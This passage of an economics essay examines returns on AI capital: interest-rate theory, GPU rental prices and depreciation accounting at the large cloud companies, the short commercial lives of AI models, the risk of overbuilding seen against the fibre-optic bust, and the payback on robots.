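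Eichengreen supported the price explanation, but with serious doubts. In two centuries of American data, real interest rates appear unusually high around 1980, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. He could not explain why capital goods prices turned downwards then, since spending on research did not change noticeably. He also noted that interest is an important part of the cost of producing investment goods, so low interest rates may also have made machines cheaper.

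The fall in prices could also reverse. Lian, Novta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund attribute cheaper machinery to faster productivity growth in the industries that make it and to growing international trade, which forced domestic producers to cut prices. New trade barriers would put upward pressure on prices.

### Bond yields and the return on private capital

All these estimates concern interest rates on government bonds, and the owner of a factory or a robot may earn a quite different return. Reis (2022), in *Which r-star, public bonds or private investment?*, measured the return on private capital by dividing the income of businesses after wages and depreciation by the value of their capital at current prices. In the United States this return has been roughly constant for fifty years. Between 2000 and 2020 the gap between private returns and government bond yields widened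 by 1 to 3 percentage points in advanced economies.

Reis's main measure leaves out changes in the price of capital goods, which are central to Trammell's argument. When Reis added them, private returns rose slightly after 2000, because capital goods prices were falling a little more slowly than before. After-tax returns trended upwards because governments had cut company taxes. Changing how much intangible capital, such as software, was counted made little difference. When Reis excluded real estate, the American return rose very slightly, but returns in other advanced economies fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis.

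The average return on capital can stay flat while the return on one more machine falls, for example if firms gain market power and charge higher prices. Reis counts the extra profits as part of the return on capital. He also tried to estimate the return on additional investment and found no downward trend, though the estimates based on individual industries are very noisy.

These findings weaken the case that investors as a whole have suffered from falling returns, but they are a weak test of Thwaites's mechanism. The data are too rough to show a fall of 0.2 points. The relative price of capital had also levelled off by the early 2000s, so most of its fall came before the period when Reis found the widening gap.

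Economists also disagree about why bond yields fell. Investors may have become willing to pay more for the safety of government bonds and the ease of selling them. *On Falling Neutral Real Rates, Fiscal Policy and the Risk of Secular Stagnation* (2019) estimates that the interest rate consistent with a balanced economy fell by at least 3 percentage points over a generation, and attributes most of this to changes in saving and investment. Thwaites points out that the gap between corporate and government bond yields grew by less than one percentage point after 1980, while government yields fell by more than two. American shares also became more expensive relative to company earnings. So the cost of raising money probably fell for many firms, even if the profits from using it did not.

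### What the elasticity of substitution changes

In Thwaites's model, the price of machines has a lasting effect on interest rates only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differs from 1.

| Elasticity | Lasting effect of cheaper machines on the interest rate | Labour's share of income | House prices and household debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls | Rises | Rise |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
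| 1.3 | Rises | Falls | Fall |

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are low. Thwaites cites a survey by Robert Chirinko of more than thirty estimates, with a median of 0.6 and only about 15 per cent of them above 1. The best-known exception is a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labour's share had fallen faster in countries where the prices of capital goods had fallen faster, and inferred an elasticity of about 1.28. Where workers receive two thirds of income, their estimate implies that an extra 10 per cent fall in the price of capital lowers labour's share by about one percentage point.

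Thwaites reused Karabarbounis and Neiman's data but looked at investment spending. If machines easily replaced workers, a lower price would lead firms to buy so many more machines that total spending on them rose. He found that spending usually fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman's statistical method gave elasticities of only 0.2 to 0.3 when he applied it, although other methods gave different results.

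Matthew Rognlie objected that the value of the capital stock had not grown enough for capital accumulation to explain the fall in labour's share. Robert Lawrence argued that technology had made each worker more productive while the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines was below 1, a combination that can lower labour's share.

The low estimates also create a problem for Thwaites. His main model predicts that labour's share rises as interest rates fall, but labour's share fell in most countries. In 11 advanced economies, the capital stock also fell from nearly four times annual GDP around 1980 to nearly three times in 2007. If capital was worth less relative to income and earned a lower return, its share of income should have fallen.

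Higher profit margins, rising land values or the pay of managers who receive shares could explain the discrepancy. Thwaites also describes an economy in which machines easily replace ordinary workers, but both depend on a third input, such as entrepreneurs' work or intangible capital, so labour's share and investment spending can fall together.

The decades after 1980 are a poor precedent for Imas's scenario of low returns and a high labour share, because workers' share fell along with bond yields. If Trammell and Patel are right that advanced AI will push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, cheaper machines would raise interest rates in Thwaites's model and reduce labour's share further.

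### Faster growth and the choice of basket

Another historical mechanism is closer to Trammell's argument because it works through what people buy. León-Ledesma and Moro (2016), in *The rise of the service economy and the real return on capital*, start from the fact that productivity grows faster in goods production than in services, which makes services relatively expensive. In their model of the United States from 1950 to 2015, the return on capital, measured in consumption, falls as the economy grows.

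Suppose an investment returns 5 per cent a year measured in goods, while services become 2 per cent more expensive each year relative to goods. A household that spends half its budget on services earns about 4 per cent measured in what it buys. If services grow to 80 per cent of its budget, the return falls to about 3.4 per cent, even though the investment is as productive as before. This calculation does not depend on how easily machines replace workers.

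Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect AI to raise interest rates instead. They argue that people save less when they expect to be much richer. If so, bond yields can be used to infer what investors believe. If investors expected explosive growth within ten years, the real yield on a ten-year bond should already be high. If they expected consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year for five years and then by 20 per cent a year for five more, the yield would be about 13 per cent, assuming impatience of 2 per cent a year and the same satisfaction from every doubling of consumption.

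This need not contradict the low-return argument, because the return on capital in the same economy may be high when measured in machine-made goods and low when measured in human services.

If Chow and colleagues' prediction and the low-return argument both refer to the return measured in a typical household's basket of goods, they conflict about the economy itself. The prediction then requires consumption of that basket to grow rapidly, while the low-return argument requires it to grow slowly.

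The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on who gets richer, because savers demand a higher return when they expect their own consumption to grow. If most of the gains went to people who are not yet born, or who never save, today's savers would have less reason to demand a high return.

From mid-2023 to the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds mostly yielded between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, well above their yields in the 2010s but far below 13 per cent. The basket could explain such low yields despite rapid growth in machines only if investors expected human services to take nearly all spending within the life of the bond, as in the earlier example of robots with an own rate of 30 per cent. The special appeal of government bonds does not fully explain the low yields either, because the gap that Reis measured widened by at most 3 percentage points in twenty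 years.

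## Returns on data centres and robots

A machine's rent shows what its owner earns more directly than a bond yield does, and AI servers now have a busy rental market. Suppose a company buys servers for 100, rents them out for five years and then scraps them. The servers earn 40 in the first year, after electricity and upkeep. The company could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, so it discounts future rents at that rate. A rent of 40 due in a year is worth 40/1.08 today, or about 37, and the same rent due in two years is worth about 34.

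| Yearly change in rent | Rent in year five | Value today of all five rents | Time to get 100 back | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 2.5 years | 29% |
| −10% | 26 | 133 | 2.7 years | 21% |
| −30% | 10 | 93 | 3.9 years | 5% |

In the last case the company collects 111 but is still worse off than if it had invested the 100 elsewhere. The servers break even if rents fall by about 26 per cent a year. Running them for longer helps much less when rents fall quickly. A sixth year of use would add 25 to their value if rents were flat, but only 4 if rents fell by 30 per cent a year.

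A fall of 26 per cent a year is a realistic danger. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate that quality-adjusted prices of AI hardware fell by about 27 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024. If rents had fallen as fast, the servers would have earned slightly less than 8 per cent.

### What Nvidia's chips rent for

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in September 2022. Data on its early rental prices come from the newsletter Latent Space. Data for 2024 and 2025 come from an index by the data firm Silicon Data, which Crosley (2025) reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts, using a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

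There are several competing measures of GPU rental prices for late 2026. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives prices from the trading platform Ornn. The Chinese news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, from 钛媒体, lists the cloud company Nebius's prices for customers who rent without a contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares transaction prices with advertised rates.

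| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rentals | About $4.70, later over $8 | Market rate | Latent Space |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Trading platform | 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Trading platform | 정 |
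| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius, no contract | 钛媒体 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

These figures do not support the claim, which Patel called famous in June 2026, that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. None of the 2026 prices reaches the $4.70 charged for the first rentals. The closest evidence for the claim is a SemiAnalysis report that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years before. Keeping the same rate is unusual for an ageing chip, but it isn't an increase. Rents had risen since a low point in the autumn of 2025, and comparing against that may have made the claim seem plausible.

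Rents fell from $4.70 to $2.74 in just over three years, or roughly 15 per cent a year, though the two prices come from different kinds of market. By the arithmetic of the server example, an owner whose rents followed that path would have done well. But an owner whose contracts ran out in October 2025 had to accept $1.70 or wait, when nobody knew that rents were about to recover.

Newer chips rent for more because they do more work in an hour. 정 reports that in September 2026 the H200 cost $4.56 an hour and the B200 cost $6.75, which was about twice the price of the H100. On 1 October, Nebius raised its price for the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and for the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. By 28 November the B200 was at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The November figures are "implied" prices, so they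 may not be comparable with what Nebius charges.

### Why the rent on an old chip can rise

Customers want computing work done and mostly don't mind which chip does it. Suppose an old chip completes one job an hour, a new chip completes three, and customers pay $3 a job. Ignoring electricity, the old chip rents for $3 an hour and the new one for $9. When many more new chips arrive, the price of a job might fall to $2, and the old chip would earn $2 an hour. If a better AI model then makes each job more useful, customers might pay $4 a job, and the old chip would earn more than at the start, although it is no faster. Patel explained the recovery in H100 rents by arguing that as models get smarter, an hour of computing has more valuable uses, so giving one up means losing more value.

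More efficient algorithms can raise or lower the rent on chips. Suppose a new technique doubles the number of jobs each chip completes an hour. If the price of a job has to fall by 40 per cent to attract enough customers for the extra work, each chip earns 20 per cent more than before, but if it has to fall by 60 per cent, each chip earns 20 per cent less. The result depends on whether demand for AI work runs out, just as labour's share did in Trammell's model. The price of AI work is therefore a poor guide to chip rents. The index that Bontadini and colleagues built from token prices combines hardware and software gains, so it can fall steeply while chip rents rise.

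Some techniques run well only on the latest hardware, which widens the gap between old and new chips. The investor Tunguz tracked the difference in rent between the H200 and the newer B200. It shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when many B200s came on to the market, and grew to $1.80 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Tunguz reads the wider gap as a sign that new models make older chips lose value. But rents on both chips were rising at the time, and a gap in dollars grows when both prices rise by the same proportion.

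Strong demand and a reduced supply of new servers both contributed to the jump in rents in early 2026. SemiAnalysis describes a rush for computing as AI agents spread and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Memory prices were also rising steeply. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases. Fewer new servers arrived, so the owners of old ones could charge more. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. SemiAnalysis arranges rental deals and sells data to investors, so it has some financial interest in a busy market, but the other sources also show rents rising during 2026.

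Newer chips still provide computing at a lower price than older ones. Epoch AI calculates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on the H100 or H200, and that buyers spent more than fifty times as much on the GB300 as on those older chips. Once enough of the new chips are running, owners of the old ones will have to compete on price.

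### How long the chips stay useful

Companies spread the cost of a server over its useful life, the period in which they expect to use it, instead of counting it all as an expense in the year they buy it. Servers that cost 100 add 33 a year to expenses if their assumed life is three years, 20 if it is five, and 17 if it is six. If the servers earn 40 in their first year before this expense, reported profit for that year is 7, 20 or 23, depending only on the assumed life.

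Large technology companies used to assume that their servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six, according to Cooper (2026), *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Amazon went from four years to five in 2022, which cut that year's expenses by $3.6 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Microsoft went from four to six in its 2023 financial year. In early 2025, Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, and recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs'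 review of Meta's filings.

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks companies use the longer lives to exaggerate profits. In late 2025 he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Companies answer that old chips remain useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The physical evidence supports Nadella's claim. Google's cloud service kept Nvidia's P100 for nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's kept the V100 for eight (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*).

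Zeoli also corrects the widely repeated claim that 9 per cent of H100s fail each year. It comes from a training run in which Meta counted every interruption, most of which a restart would fix. A university computing centre with about 1,000 A100s and H100s replaced only six, an annual rate of 0.4 per cent for the A100s and 0.8 per cent for the H100s.

A chip that still works may be worth very little. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building computers from discarded chips, collected second-hand prices up to March 2026. A V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for $60, and an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2020 sold for $1,900. The A100 price favours companies that write chips off over six years, because the chip kept 16 per cent of its launch price after nearly six years, while a six-year schedule would have written it down to about 3 per cent. But the sale took place during a shortage, and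 a price at the end of six years is weak evidence of how much value the chip lost in its first two.

Cooper doubts that the companies are misreporting. Two companies can use the same server for different periods, and one that plans to sell early should subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. Assuming too long a life also leads to embarrassing charges later. Cooper worries more about American accounting rules, which let a company depreciate a whole installation over a single life. Suppose 70 of the 100 went on chips that last four years and 30 on cooling and power equipment that lasts ten. Separate schedules give a yearly expense of 20.5, while a single six-year life gives 16.7. International rules require separate schedules for significant parts.

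Even when a company depreciates its servers over the correct useful life, a poor investment can look profitable for a while. In the example where rents fall by 30 per cent a year, a five-year life is exactly right. The company reports a profit of 20 in the first year and 8 in the second, roughly breaks even in the third, and then makes losses of 6 and 10. If it doubles its purchases every year, most of its servers are always new, and its yearly profit is 12 per cent of what the fleet cost. When it stops growing and buys the same number each year, its profit drops to 2 per cent, although the individual servers are no different. Since AI companies have been expanding very fast, their present profits may be due in large part to how new their equipment is.

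Rajgopal separates the accounting question from the questions of how much a company must spend to keep its position and whether it earns more than its funding costs. Knowing that an eight-year-old chip still runs doesn't answer any of the three. Changing the assumed useful life also doesn't alter what an investment earns, because the cash coming in stays the same.

### Spending, cash and reported profits

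Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Bloomberg compiled the total, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026 alone, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

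Accounting choices also affect reported capital spending. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. As a result, according to CFO Dive, more of its future leases will fall into a category that doesn't count as capital spending. The company's capital spending forecast for the year dropped from $190 billion to $175 billion, although it planned to use just as many buildings.

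The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, and it can be negative even when the investments earn an excellent return. For example, the servers whose rents stay at 40 a year earn 29 per cent. A company that doubles its purchases of these servers every year and spends 100 this year will receive only 39 from those it bought earlier, so its free cash flow will be minus 61. If it then keeps its purchases at 100 a year, it will eventually collect 200 a year and have 100 left after paying for new servers.

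If rents fell by 30 per cent a year, the same company would have only 11 left over. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, consider this the more lasting problem. Chips need replacing so often that even a successful data centre may leave little cash for its shareholders. Buildings last longer, and Epoch AI found that they made up 39 per cent of the growth in Microsoft's physical assets, compared with 57 per cent for computing equipment.

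Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that a new data centre pays for itself in about a year. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running one costs about $0.2 million a year. At those prices the owner would recover the cost in five to eight months.

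Few owners earn that much, because the quoted prices are for customers who want no commitment, and the calculation assumes that the rack is never idle. The quotes equal $10 to $16 per chip per hour. At $6.75 an hour, the price of renting a B200 in September 2026, the same rack would take 13 months to pay for itself, or nearly two years if customers used it 60 per cent of the time. The biggest customers sign contracts for four or five years at lower rates. According to SemiAnalysis, these usually return 13 to 19 per cent a year to the data centre's owner. At 15 per cent, with equal payments for five years and equipment worth nothing at the end, the owner would take more than three years to recover the cost.

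No cloud company publishes the return on its AI servers. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the largest companies don't separate AI from their older cloud business, which probably still brings in most of the revenue. The three largest had combined cloud revenue of about $350 billion over four quarters, growing by more than 20 per cent a year. In April 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if the company had had more computing capacity, as CoStar reported. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the servers are profitable. Microsoft, Meta and Google all announced higher spending that month, but only Google convinced investors that the spending was paying off, according to *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026).

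### Models lose value faster than chips

AI companies also invest in models, which lose value much faster than the chips. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the weekly sales of hundreds of model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year, even though models do not wear out. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older versions had almost no effect.

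The market grew about twelvefold in a typical version's first year, so versions still on sale at the end of that year earned nearly as many dollars as before. Growth was slower outside OpenRouter, where many business customers also find it harder to switch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a profit margin of 60 per cent and market growth closer to that of the largest AI companies, a version recovers its development cost only if, within a month or so of launch, its sales reach a yearly rate of about three times that cost. Few versions could do this on their own, but a company carries much of what it learns into its next model, and this knowledge loses value more slowly, at 40 to 50 per cent a year.

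Owning a chip is safer than owning a model, because the same chip can run whichever model customers prefer. This helps explain how H100 rents could recover in 2026 even though leading model versions on OpenRouter typically lost nearly all of their revenue share within a year.

### Price falls, competition and too much capacity

Cheaper machines, competition and overbuilding can all reduce what an owner earns, and the server example shows how much their effects differ. A server initially costs 100 and earns a steady 40 a year, a return of 29 per cent. That return attracts competitors, and rents fall as they buy servers too. Competition alone lowers the rent to 25 a year, at which a new server still earns an ordinary return of 8 per cent.

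Now suppose that after one year, equally good servers unexpectedly cost 50. The new owners need a rent of only 12.5, so competition pushes everyone's rent down to that level. The first owner's rents are then worth only 75 in total, a loss of 25, while the newcomers still earn 8 per cent. If everyone had expected the price fall, it would have caused no such loss, as with the robots in the earlier example.

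Overbuilding hurts the owners of both old and new servers. If companies install twice as many servers as customers want at a rent of 40, half stand idle. An average server then earns 20 a year, and its rents over its life are worth 80. Actual earnings could be lower, because an owner with idle servers will accept any rent that covers the electricity. These losses can occur without technical progress or a fall in demand for AI.

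Competition and extra supply seem to account for much of the fall in H100 rents up to 2025. Crosley counts more than 300 companies entering the rental market, and SemiAnalysis says owners cut prices to keep their chips busy before newer ones arrived. The shortage of 2026 is hard to reconcile with overbuilding so far. Overbuilding could still happen, because companies order capacity long before they know how much they will need. Carpinelli and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said that after demand grows by about 1,000 per cent a year for two years, nobody can usefully predict the third year.

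Owners of fibre-optic cable made this mistake around 2000. During the 1990s telephone companies and start-ups laid cable across America and under the oceans, and many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later showed that it was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, a network built for two years of doubling every 100 days would have been using less than 3 per cent of its capacity when the two years were up.

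The surplus of cable capacity grew when engineers learned to send many colours of light through one strand of glass, which let existing cables carry far more data without any digging. Prices collapsed as owners competed for traffic. If the price of carrying data falls by 60 per cent while traffic doubles, revenue drops by a fifth. Global Crossing, which had built one of the largest international networks, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion, and new investors later bought a controlling stake for $250 million. Traffic could support the price they paid, and internet users had cheap connections for years.

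Debt turned a bad investment into a bankruptcy, as it had for American railways. A third of US railroad bonds defaulted after the panic of 1873, according to the historian Liaquat Ahamed, whose book on the crash Nadella has recommended. *Satya Nadella calls '1873' the book to be read* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ahamed thinks Nadella misread the book.

A surplus of chips would probably not last as long as the surplus of cable. Cable stays usable for decades and costs little to keep, whereas newer chips would replace the surplus ones within a few years. The owners of the surplus chips would benefit little from this, because they would have only those few years to earn their money back.

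### Robots

Good evidence on what robots earn is much scarcer. There is no public record of robot rents comparable to the H100's, and most quoted payback periods come from companies that sell robots. Sellers tend to describe successful customers, and a factory that gave up on its robots has little reason to publish the results. Binder's six-week payback assumes a future robot that needs no human help, so it isn't a measurement.

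The return on a robot depends heavily on how much human help it needs and how much it costs to install. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and does 2,000 hours of work a year that would otherwise cost $20 an hour. It saves $40,000 a year and pays for itself in six months. If a technician paid $30 an hour has to spend half an hour helping it for every hour it works, the yearly saving falls to $10,000 and the payback period rises to two years. If adapting the factory costs another $20,000, the payback period becomes four years, by which time a better robot may be on sale for much less.

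Some firms rent out robots by the month or by the hour, which should eventually give economists better data. Advertised rents are hard to interpret because they may include repairs, software and staff who take control of a robot remotely when it gets stuck. Firms may also be charging less than cost to win their first customers. A reliable estimate of the return would need records for a whole fleet, including idle robots, that show how many hours people spent helping the robots and what the robots sold for afterwards.
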